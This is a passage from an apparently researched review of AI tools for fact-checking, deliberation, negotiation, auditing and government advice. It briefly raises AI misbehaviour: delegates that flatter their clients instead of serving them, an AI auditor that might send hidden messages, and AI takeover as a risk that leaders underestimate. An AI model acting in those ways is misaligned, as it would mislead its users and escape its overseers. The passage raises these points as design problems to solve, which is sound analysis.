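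Checking everything someone reads would be expensive. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software sends five requests to a model for each of those 600 sentences, and each request uses 1,000 tokens, an hour of reading would use 3 million tokens. Forethought says this is probably excessive and estimates that it would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. At the prices implied by its estimate for notes, $10 to $100 per million tokens, the cost would be $30 to $300.

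Most people would not pay that for an hour's reading, but publishers and platforms could spread the cost. At the same prices, checking a 100-sentence article once would cost $5 to $50, or at most a twentieth of a cent per reader if 100,000 people read it. Forethought suggests starting with peer reviewers, journalists and legislative staff, who have more reason to care about a misused citation. A button that compares a claim with the paper it cites would be useful on its own and simpler to build.

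False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of sentences, a reader would see 12 unjustified warnings an hour and might soon ignore all warnings. It is also hard to say when emotional language is manipulative, because a report of a famine that didn't upset anyone would arguably be misleading.

### Tracking who is reliable

Forethought's third sketch describes a tool that would rate politicians, pundits and companies on their past statements. The tool would collect someone's public statements, take a dated sample, and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. AI would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did. Users would see a separate rating for each type of statement and could examine the method. They might learn, for example, that a chief executive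 is accurate about sales but always late with new products.

Evaluating a single claim might take thousands of tokens, and a useful record might cover hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. Forethought estimates the total cost at a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. At $10 per million tokens, checking 200 claims with 3,000 tokens each would cost $6, which is cheap if thousands of voters use the result.

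Small samples give rough ratings. If 80 of 100 sampled claims are true, the real proportion could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, so a politician who scores 80 may be no more honest than one who scores 74. The AI's mistakes would make the ratings less accurate still. If it misjudges one claim in ten, regardless of who made it, someone who tells the truth 95 per cent of the time will score about 86 and someone who tells it 75 per cent of the time will score about 70, so their order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 16. But if the mistakes mainly affect one party's politicians, the order could be wrong, and a larger sample would not help.

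**Vague claims.** A politician who says crime is "out of control" might mean that it rose last year, that it is higher than a decade ago, or that people are afraid. Forethought tentatively suggests scoring each plausible meaning and taking a weighted average. Suppose crime fell last year but the other two meanings are true. If the first meaning has half the weight, the politician scores 50 per cent, while one who said plainly that crime rose last year scores zero. Averaging therefore rewards vagueness, though a separate score for clarity would reduce that advantage. Forethought would be stricter with AI systems, penalising any statement that someone could read as false.

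For disputed claims, Forethought would either let users choose which sources to trust or mark the claim as controversial. Letting users choose could leave two voters with opposite ratings of the same senator, each apparently confirmed by software. Marking the claim as controversial is more honest, but it gives people an incentive to manufacture controversy, as the tobacco companies did. Showing how the rating changes with the sources chosen would at least let both voters see why they disagree.

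People could game their ratings by making only safe statements or by deleting old ones that turned out badly. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and who makes interesting claims. For predictions, a more exact remedy is to compare people on questions they have all answered, as forecasting contests already do.

**Defamation suits.** Someone with a bad rating might sue. Forethought thinks it would probably help to publish the full method and make clear that the ratings are only its output. That might help a defendant explain an error, but anyone wrongly labelled would still have a grievance. A service that judged 200 claims by each of 1,000 public figures, with a 1 per cent error rate, would publish 2,000 mistaken verdicts about named people. A rich plaintiff could also exhaust a small charity's budget with a suit he would lose. Letting people reply to verdicts and correcting errors quickly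 would be fairer and safer. Forethought also suggests starting with ratings that companies use internally or that investors buy, which would keep most verdicts out of public view.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance tracing, another of the sketches, would show where a claim came from. Software would break documents into individual claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow citations back to the original data, and infer the likely source where the author cites nothing. It would also score each link's reliability, checking for conflicts of interest and for groups of papers that mainly cite each other. A public database would store the results so nobody had to repeat the work, and readers could tap on a claim to see its history.

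Source tracing might have exposed bixonimania, an invented disease that seemed to have many independent sources because chatbots and researchers kept repeating it. A provenance tree would have shown every path leading back to a few preprints by a fictional author. Such a system would treat a chatbot that can't show its sources as weak evidence, which would give the chatbot's developer a reason to make its answers traceable.

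Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building this, but it warns that errors accumulate when one AI judgement depends on another. If the software traces each link correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will trace a whole chain of five links correctly only about 77 per cent of the time. Very broad coverage would also be expensive. Early users would get little from the system until it covered a great deal, so its designers would learn slowly from them. Forethought suggests beginning with parts that are useful alone, such as a map of the sources in one scientific field.

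Judging how far to trust a claim is more subjective than tracing where it came from, which is mostly a matter of fact, even if citations can be ambiguous. A project that mixes the two could lose readers who accept its sourcing but disagree with its judgments.

### The epistemic stack and its competition

The Future of Life Foundation, or FLF, which funds work on AI tools for reasoning, keeps these tasks apart in what it calls a "full epistemic stack". The stack has three layers:

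- **Ingestion** turns a mass of papers, articles and videos into material that software can work with.
- **Structure** records who said what and when, what evidence supports it, and which claims contradict it.
- **Assessment** is deciding what to believe, or what to investigate next.

The separation matters because people who reject each other's conclusions could still share the first two layers. FLF also wants the work to accumulate. A report from a current AI research tool usually serves one person and is not reused, whereas later investigators could build on a shared map of the evidence.

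In 2026 FLF held a competition for methods of building such maps. The announcement, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, appeared on 4 June, and entrants had until 19 July. FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and chose three test cases that are difficult in different ways.

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and the evidence is vast. In early 2024, two men debated it for more than 15 hours for a stake of $100,000, and both judges decided that the virus had spread naturally from animals. Yet six analyses of the same evidence, all using Bayes' theorem, gave answers that differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude. Smaller disagreements can add up to a gap that large. If two analysts consider 20 independent pieces of evidence and differ by a factor of 14 on each, always in the same direction, their final odds will differ by about 23 orders of magnitude. A good map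 of the evidence would show which pieces they disagree about most.

The second case was whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. This question is essentially settled, so the task was to show what the reassuring answer depends on and where it is weakest. The third case was whether eggs are good for you, an everyday question so vague that much of the work is deciding what to ask.

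By late November FLF had published its results. *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) describes an entry that won one of the smallest awards, which FLF labelled "Promising". Lewis had already built HowTruthful, a website that shows one statement at a time with the arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page. For the contest, he added instructions for an AI agent to break an essay or video into separate statements, connect them, and make each one understandable alone, for example by changing "It looks blue" to "The sky looks blue". People still rate whether the statements are true, because Lewis does not want them to hand that judgement to AI.

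FLF noted that the judges disagreed about HowTruthful's sparse design, as they had about the interfaces of other entries. FLF also wanted more technical development so that many people could use the tool together. About 200 people joined the contest's online forum, so there is some interest in building these tools. But the prizes reflect judges' opinions, and two of the three cases have no agreed answer to score against. A stronger test would give some people the tool and others an ordinary search engine, ask both groups about a dispute that was later settled, and see which group came closer to the truth.

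### How accurate an AI fact-checker needs to be

The reliability of a fact-checking tool's warnings depends on how many of the claims it checks are false. Suppose a tool judges 90 per cent of both true and false claims correctly, and examines 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It will catch 90 of the false ones but also flag 90 of the 900 true ones, so half its warnings will be wrong. If half the claims were false, nine out of ten warnings would be right. The same software could therefore work well on posts that users have already flagged and badly on everything in a newspaper. This is a reason to use people's judgment or other signals to select what to check, as Community Notes does, before trying to annotate the whole web.

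Persuasion researchers can tolerate some errors from their fact-checking software because they average its verdicts over thousands of claims, but errors in a warning on a single article can't be averaged out. AI checkers also depend on the quality of the sources they find. The chatbots that accepted bixonimania as a real disease had published papers to rely on, and a checker that searched the same papers would probably have accepted it too.

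There is better evidence that an AI correction can change someone's mind. The rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments described earlier worked well, which is encouraging for tools that show corrections next to a claim as someone reads it. But those participants knew they had been misled, and each rebuttal answered the claims they had just heard. A reader who glances at a two-sentence note gets much less than they did, and may resent the note. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which people reacted badly to corrections from other users.

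### Readers who do not want correction

Forethought accepts that most people won't seek these tools out. One answer is to build them into websites and browsers that people already use, as X did. Another is to build them for experts, whose work could then benefit everyone else, just as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at the satellite data. A third is to sell protection against manipulation, as companies sell antivirus software.

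Forethought expects most of the benefit of these tools to come from changing what people are willing to say. Suppose a false claim would gain a politician 10,000 votes, and being caught would lose them 30,000. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 6,000 votes, which is less than the gain. If AI raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to 15,000, which is more than the gain. Forethought compares honesty to corruption, which is rare in some societies and routine in others partly because people expect others to behave the same way. Easier checking could make lying rare in a society where it had been routine.

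But AI changes only the chance of being caught. If the politician's supporters don't mind the lie, so that he loses 8,000 votes when exposed instead of 30,000, he still gains by lying even if everyone finds out. Dishonest speakers will also try to keep that loss small, and Forethought expects them to call the ratings unreliable and perhaps set up rival tools. The tools should therefore do more to deter dishonesty by people who depend on a mixed or sceptical audience, such as a company seeking investors, than by a politician whose voters would support him anyway.

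## Tools for deliberation and negotiation

People who agree on the facts can still fail to act together. Residents of a growing town may accept the same population forecast but disagree about what to build. They need help finding proposals that most of them can accept. Two governments may both prefer an arms limit to an arms race, yet never agree on one because neither will reveal how much it would concede, or because neither trusts the other to comply. They need help bargaining, and then a way to check that both sides keep the agreement. Thousands of people have taken part in tests of AI tools for finding common ground, but tools for high-stakes bargaining and inspection are still mostly designs.

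### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known tool for finding common ground is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) modelled it on mediators who meet each person privately before proposing something everyone might accept.

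In a typical session, about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion and the reasons for it. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
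4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows people the drafts that do best. They rank these drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
5. Each person writes a private critique of the statement. The models use the critiques to produce revised versions, which the group ranks again. People then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

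The voting rule can favour a compromise that few people would put first. Suppose two of the five want to lower the voting age now, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try the change in local elections. If everyone voted only for their favourite, the trial would come last. But in one-on-one comparisons it would beat "lower it now" by three votes to two, because those who want to keep 18 prefer a trial to the full change, and it would beat "keep it at 18" by the same margin. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up that Tessler co-wrote, mentions the Schulze method, which always picks a draft that beats every other draft one-on-one, if there is one. If the fifth person also wanted the full change, "lower it now" would win every comparison, and the minority would get nothing from the vote and have to rely on its critiques.

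The election seems to matter more than the drafting. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the predicted rankings and the vote contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, 75 groups of six each had a member act as mediator, with some training and a promised bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. Speed may be the more useful advantage, since the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

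The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they simply liked whatever they had worked on longest, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the critiques. Participants preferred the statements that used the critiques.

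Groups also ended up less divided. The gap between the shares of people on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. However, opinions converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the cause was mediation rather than anything specific to AI.

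Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, participants heard no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

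The surveys took place immediately after the sessions, so the shifts they recorded are weak evidence of lasting agreement. In the largest British study of AI persuasion, about 60 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o had worn off a month later. Later work has mostly extended or criticised the system, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

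*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that the experiments measured how highly people ranked a statement, which is closer to measuring customer satisfaction than deliberation. A group might endorse "immigration policy should be firm but fair" without its members understanding one another. The paper suggests using a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who share concerns also come to favour the same policies. If they do, they have probably connected their reasons to their conclusions. Agreement on the final wording alone may only mean that the AI found a phrase nobody objects to.

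Other critics think the system misreads Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's point that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus, and that a system trained to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation, which private messages to a machine cannot build.

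Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse the statement because they consider the process fair. This answers the complaint about forced consensus better than the complaint about measurement, because the ratings don't show whether a statement describes a disagreement fairly or only vaguely.

### Whose views the summaries lose

The Habermas Machine represented minority views reasonably well. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority position, and the first statements gave that position the same weight. After the critiques, its weight rose to 36 per cent. The researchers measured positions only on a scale from agreement to disagreement, so the statements could still have left out a person's unusual reason for reaching the majority's conclusion.

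The evidence is less reassuring when models summarise many opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models each summarise 1,000 opinions on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own opinion a minority view. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order in which a model receives the contributions also affects its summary. A person's influence could then depend on when they contributed.

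These findings are compatible. A lone dissenter in a group of five is a fifth of the group and can object to the draft, whereas ten people with an unusual concern are only 1 per cent of a thousand and may never see a draft. Dividing the thousand into 200 groups of five would not solve the problem, because the ten could be in at most ten groups and the other 190 would never hear their concern. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that the prediction step can also be unfair, because models may be worse at guessing the preferences of people who write in non-standard English.

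### How Polis groups opinions

Polis, a tool from the Computational Democracy Project, lets participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into clusters, so nobody has to declare a party. It then looks for statements that every cluster supports, much as Community Notes looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

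Suppose 80 per cent of a town's voters fall into one cluster and 20 per cent into another. In the large cluster 90 per cent support a stadium, and in the small one 20 per cent do, which makes 76 per cent of all voters. A riverside path has 70 per cent support in both. An ordinary poll would put the stadium first. Polis can instead multiply the clusters' rates of agreement, which puts the path first, with 0.49 against 0.18 for the stadium.

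Votes don't explain why people want a path, so organisers have begun using language models to sort and summarise the statements.

### Two consultations and what they changed

Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis in early 2025 to ask what residents wanted by 2050. *We Asked. You answered*, the published results, reports that 7,890 people voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days and contributed about 4,000 ideas. The average participant therefore voted on about 131 ideas, or 3 per cent of the total, and the software had to place people on the map using only those votes. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

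Volunteers in eight groups then combined the results with their own proposals. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the county's governing body received in April 2026, contains nine priorities. One includes developing the riverfront. A county leader quoted in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* said that redeveloping it had more than 80 per cent positive feedback. The planning commission has also re-sorted the votes to help draft a land-use plan, which it expects to finish by the end of 2027 (Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter*, 2026). The votes have influenced planning documents, but it is hard to say by how much, because the volunteers had ideas of their own. It is also unclear how well the participants represented the county's 150,000 people, because the organisers collected no demographic information, as Bowling Green Daily News' *BG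 2050* reported at the time.

The London borough of Camden ran a consultation on social care from September 2025 to March 2026 but used little of the AI it had planned to try. More than 1,200 residents submitted priorities through a platform that predicts how people would vote on ideas they have not seen. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that the council ignored these predictions because of unresolved technical questions. A second platform was meant to let a panel of 41 residents run their own discussions, but the residents still needed facilitators and found it harder to use than Zoom. Hardly anyone used a third tool, which answered questions from a library of trusted documents.

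In the last phase, 30 of the panel members met on Zoom with human facilitators. They agreed on expectations of the council, the government and others, with 83 to 97 per cent support. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) asked the council's cabinet only to note these expectations, not to make a formal decision. The expectations will inform a care strategy due for approval in 2027. The council already did most of what residents suggested, so the most immediate result was a plan to improve its information and advice. The council credits outreach through local groups for the high turnout and says technology alone does not guarantee it.

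Camden's experience fits the point in *Habermolt* (2026) that an AI mediator saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would hand part of the decision to AI. *The Deliberative Deficit* warns that simulated citizens tend to drift towards a model's default opinions as they deliberate, so a simulated assembly could reach a consensus that no real assembly would.

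### Bargaining without revealing your limit

Consultations work best when people say what they want, but negotiators can lose money by being honest. Suppose a railway company needs a farmer's land. She would accept £6 million and the company would pay up to £8 million, so any price in between would benefit both. But if she admits her limit, the company will offer £6 million. So she asks for £9 million, the company offers £5 million, and the talks fail.

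Forethought imagines giving each side an AI delegate, which would read the relevant documents, interview its client, and ask further questions only when something important was unclear. Both delegates would talk to a neutral AI mediator run by a third party that both sides trust. If, for example, one side would accept as little as £6 million and the other would pay up to £8 million, the mediator would propose £7 million and delete what it had been told. If the limits did not overlap, it would report only that no deal was possible. A human mediator can keep the limits secret but would still remember them, and might later work for a competitor.

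Even if the mediator forgets both sides' limits, the company can work out the farmer's limit if it knows that the mediator always splits the difference. From a price of £7 million and its own limit of £8 million, it can tell that she would have accepted £6 million. That would help the company if it later wanted to buy another of her fields.

The farmer also has a reason to lie to the mediator. Suppose she thinks the company's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £6 million to £10 million, and that the company will report it honestly. If she tells the truth, they always reach a deal, at an average price of £7 million, and she gains £1 million on average. If she claims her limit is £7 million, a quarter of the deals fail, but the rest have an average price of £7.75 million. Her average gain, counting the failed deals, rises to about £1.3 million. The company can reason the same way,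 and if both exaggerate, more deals fail.

A mediator could remove the temptation to lie by picking a price at random, without looking at either limit, and completing the sale only if both sides accept. Neither side could then gain by lying, but a price drawn evenly from £5 million to £9 million would fall between the two true limits only half the time. Economists have proved that no mechanism can avoid this kind of trade-off in general. Forethought therefore aims for a system in which lying seldom helps, or it is hard to tell when it would.

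AI may help more when the parties can trade across many issues. Ten issues with three options each allow 59,049 possible packages. Human negotiators will discuss a few, while software could compare them all and find, for example, that one side cares about the date and the other about the price.

Some evidence supports parts of this design. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, an AI system that negotiates in ordinary language, ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league of the board game Diplomacy. This is evidence that AI can bargain for one side, in a game where players gain at each other's expense. The Habermas Machine is evidence that AI can mediate, but its participants had no money or territory to lose by being honest. Forethought suggests starting with low stakes, such as the office thermostat. It says the security needed for high-stakes talks does not yet exist, and that nobody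 has solved the problem of delegates that please their clients in the moment instead of serving their interests.

### Checking that agreements are kept

Many agreements fail because each side expects the other to cheat, and the inspections that would reassure them would also reveal secrets. Structured transparency means arranging access to information so that someone can learn only the answer to an agreed question.

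In Forethought's version, two organisations hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of one organisation's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Its report answers the questions and describes how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both organisations get the report, and the auditor's copy of the records is deleted. Two governments could use such an auditor to confirm that neither had trained an AI model above an agreed size, without either seeing how the other trains its models.

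The choice of questions matters as much as the deletion. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so a government allowed to ask whatever it liked could locate a secret laboratory without seeing a document.

The same method could let the public check its institutions. In Britain, hundreds of people who ran post offices were wrongly prosecuted because of faulty accounting software called Horizon. An AI system with access to the Post Office's internal records might have detected that they contradicted the organisation's public claims. Forethought suggests testing such systems on documents from old cases that are now public, such as the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud.

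Agreements also need a way to settle disputes. Few people will sue over a £5,000 contract if the case would cost £10,000, so the contract depends on trust. An AI arbitrator that cost £50 would make it enforceable. It would collect evidence from both sides, simulate a debate between reasonable views, and explain its ruling. The loser could pay to have humans review the ruling. Forethought proposes running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary arbitration and comparing the results. That would be a good way to test it on routine cases, though the comparison would rely on the human arbitrators' rulings being correct.

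No one has yet demonstrated the hardest parts of this. An auditor can read every record and still be wrong if the records are fake. Forethought suggests building systems that try to tell whether their environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often they succeed. Each side would also need proof that the auditor was running the agreed software, could not send out hidden messages, and had deleted the data. Current AI can do much of the reading for a cooperative institution, but auditing a government determined to cheat is far harder, and that case matters most for arms control.

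### Conflicts of interest and power

These tools can only help people reach a deal if there is one that both sides would accept. If the farmer wanted at least £8 million and the company would pay at most £6 million, a perfect mediator could only save them time. Even when a deal exists, its terms depend on what each side can do without it. A tenant facing eviction can't wait as a landlord with many applicants can, so a mediator looking for terms that both prefer to no deal might propose a very high rent.

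*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a related criticism of AI consultation by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think that treating public disagreement as a technical problem removes the politics from it. Camden's panel illustrates this concern. The residents overwhelmingly agreed that central government should provide fair and sustainable funding for social care, but the government, which has the money, was not a party to the agreement.

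The objection limits these tools, but they are still useful. James Fearon blames many avoidable wars on leaders' inability to share information or make reliable promises, and confidential bargaining and inspection address both problems. But somebody still has to adopt the tools. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that verified limits on weapons could give rival states a shared interest in defence, but concedes that political and institutional barriers would stand in the way even if the states recognised that interest.

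### Collusion and extortion

Tools that help strangers trust each other work just as well for criminals. Thirty officers might each be willing to join a coup if the other twenty-nine would, but the first to say so risks arrest. A confidential mediator could reveal their willingness only if all thirty were willing. Companies could fix prices in the same way, and AI companies could collude against the rest of society. Small groups with clear common interests already find it easier to organise than the public does.

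A different danger is that inspection and enforcement tools could make extortion easier. A threat that would also hurt the person making it is often hard to believe. If software could prove that the threat would be carried out automatically, the victim would have more reason to give in. Forethought warns of a race to extort opponents this way, and of people binding themselves to choices before they are wise enough to make them.

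Forethought replies that people should build "defence-favoured" coordination tools, which do more to protect society than to help people attack it. It gives three reasons. The benefits are very large, including helping the public organise against plotters. Companies will develop the technology anyway, probably with less care. And some designs offer little to bad actors, such as open facilitation of group discussions, or widely available software that finds loopholes in constitutions and company charters before someone exploits them. Forethought admits that it is not confident which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis by others.

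Openness does make a tool much less useful to plotters, so the reply works for public consultations. It works less well for bargaining and arms inspection, where tools are valuable because they keep secrets. Hiding each side's limits but publishing the final agreement, or at least showing it to a regulator, would partly solve this. Honest negotiators would lose little. A cartel would avoid the regulated mediator and build its own, and the harder a trustworthy mediator is to build, the more this would hinder the cartel.

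The argument that the tools are coming anyway also supports some projects more than others. Forethought expects companies to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, while governments adopt such tools slowly and the cost of computing favours the rich. Speeding up negotiation software in general would therefore mostly help those who can already coordinate. The argument better supports work on confidential inspection and on tools that very large groups can use, which the market is likely to neglect.

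## AI advice for governments and other decision-makers

Forecasts, fact-checks and draft treaties are useful only when somebody acts on them, and that person may have only ten minutes to decide and know little about the subject. The agendas therefore also call for AI advisers that would gather the information relevant to a particular decision and explain it to the decision-maker, who might be a cabinet minister, a general or the head of an AI company.

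### The claim about unforced errors

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought borrows the tennis term "unforced error" to describe catastrophes that almost no powerful person wants. The main example is AI takeover, a risk that Finnveden thinks many leaders underestimate. Finnveden's own estimate of the risk would more than halve if leaders judged it accurately.

This is an estimate of what accurate beliefs are worth, and advisers may be worth much less. Suppose accurate beliefs would cut the risk from 20 to 8 per cent, but leaders listened to their advisers on only a quarter of the decisions that matter. If each decision contributed equally to the danger, the risk would fall only to 17 per cent. Competition also forces some bad decisions. The head of an AI company might correctly believe that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but release it anyway because a rival is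 about to release something worse. Better advice would not change that choice unless the companies also had a way to reach an agreement.

The researcher Carl Shulman, whose ideas influenced Finnveden's essay, made a more detailed case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Shulman expects AI to greatly change the work of politicians, civil servants, journalists and voters because that work consists mainly of thinking. He sees the most room for improvement in subjects that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what a foreign leader intends or what a new law will do. The evidence might justify 70 per cent confidence in an answer, but people with a stake in it act as though the figure were 100 per cent or zero. Shulman thinks unbiased estimates at every step would have greatly improved many policies that failed.

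### Briefings, tutors and warnings

In January 2026, Forethought published sketches of what it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help people make decisions they will still endorse later. The one most useful to governments is deep briefing. A minister would describe a decision in a sentence or two. The system would ask what matters to her, read her files and emails for context, and look up what happened in similar cases. It would then identify who has a stake in the decision and how much power they have, generate options, look for weak points in each, and list what is still unknown. The minister would get a short brief based on work that might take a team of analysts days. She could expand any part of it or rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

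Chatbots already do some of this, but Forethought sees two obstacles to doing it well. First, much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, so the system may never receive it. Second, language models give sound advice in standard situations but do worse when the answer depends on unusual details. That is a serious weakness in an adviser to a head of government, because staff deal with most of the standard situations.

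An AI tutor would plan a course around what someone already knows and why they want to learn more, fit short lessons into their working day, and watch for new developments. A politician on an AI oversight committee could learn enough to notice when a briefing was wrong. A reflection aid would work more like a coach, mostly listening, asking questions, and helping users separate what they want from what they think they should want. Forethought concedes that the people who would gain most may be the least willing to try it, and worries particularly about decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

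The last tool, a "guardian angel", would watch for actions that the user might regret. It would look for legal, financial or personal risks in messages and documents, and for signs that the user was tired or in a hurry. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it could do nothing, ask a question, give an explicit warning or, if the user had agreed, alert a trusted colleague. A basic version might only suggest waiting an hour before sending an angry email. Even this would need a very low rate of false alarms. If an official sent 2,000 messages a month and regretted one, software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce about 20 false alarms for each message the official regretted.

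### The first week of an outbreak

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he thinks good AI advisers could have prevented or greatly reduced. A simpler hypothetical case shows which parts of the problem advice can solve. Suppose a provincial hospital admits six patients with pneumonia of unknown cause on Monday.

Early in an outbreak, an AI adviser could compare the new cases with past outbreaks within minutes and tell the local health official that they look dangerous. But the official has a reason to play them down, because raising a false alarm could end his career. Shulman suspects that some officials in Wuhan held back information for similar reasons. He thinks AI would help because an official who follows advice that his superiors trust has a defence if it turns out to be wrong. He also thinks national leaders would have their own AI systems reading local reports, so they would depend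 less on the official's willingness to raise the alarm.

On Wednesday the health minister has to decide whether to stop flights from the city for a week, at a cost of £350 million. Her adviser estimates that this would cut the chance of a national epidemic from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and that an epidemic would cost £20 billion. Stopping the flights would therefore prevent an expected loss of £600 million, which is more than it would cost. Few ministers could work this out unaided in a day, so the adviser helps most with this task.

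The minister, however, has an incentive to let the flights continue. If she stops them, there will probably be no epidemic, and people will ask why she spent £350 million on nothing. Shulman proposes making the advice public. If voters knew that a trusted AI had recommended the precaution, they would blame her less if it proved unnecessary, and more if she ignored the advice and an epidemic followed.

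In early 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, kept other laboratories from testing for COVID-19 while it developed its own test, which was faulty and late. Even with good advice, the director of a local laboratory could not have overruled the agency. The president could have, and Shulman imagines an AI adviser showing him how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election.

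Other delays don't depend on anyone's judgement. Infected people may feel well for days, laboratories have to check that a test works, and contact tracers need training. An AI adviser could still identify the avoidable delays. Shulman complains that commissions went home for the weekend when deciding three days earlier would have saved many lives.

The largest savings would have come from prevention, years before the first patient. COVID-19 cost more than $10 trillion, and Shulman thinks spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. If such a pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, the expected loss would be $200 billion a year. But public health experts had warned of this risk for years without AI, and governments had not acted on their warnings. This part of the example therefore supports the case for AI advisers less than the decisions made under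 time pressure do.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the harder objection that, because politics is a contest, an opposition party might ask its own AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that most people would find this appalling, and that such tactics work only when voters blame the wrong side. He argued that if even 5 per cent of voters used honest AI to work out who was responsible, and switched parties in response, they could decide elections. This is plausible, but it depends on that 5 per cent coming from people who are not already loyal to a party.

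### How governments have used AI so far

Governments have mostly used AI for more routine work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Many streamline office work, while others help agencies process benefits, provide medical care or enforce the law. Large agencies accounted for 76 per cent of the total. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose status was known were still pilots or had not started.

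Agencies compile these counts of AI uses themselves, and the counts do not show whether anyone made a better decision. Agencies are supposed to describe their testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for an outcome. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the systems work. Brookings also cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

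Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argued that the US government was falling behind private companies and would probably fall further behind. Brookings' later evidence shows adoption speeding up, but it also shows that most of the barriers Vaintrob described remain:

- **Procurement.** Agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year starts. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, the technology would advance by 15 years' worth in that time.
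- **Secrecy.** Government data is often sensitive, scattered or still on paper. A briefing system that cannot read the relevant files will miss the facts that make a decision unusual, and technical staff may have to wait months for a security clearance.
- **Skills.** Since 2016 the US government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just under 3 per cent of the advertisements mentioned AI. From the start of 2025 it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.
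- **Trust.** Civil servants risk blame if a new tool fails and gain little if it works. Staff who had successfully expanded a pilot often credited a supervisor who gave them room to experiment. The public is also sceptical, and officials who link AI to job cuts give staff another reason to resist it.

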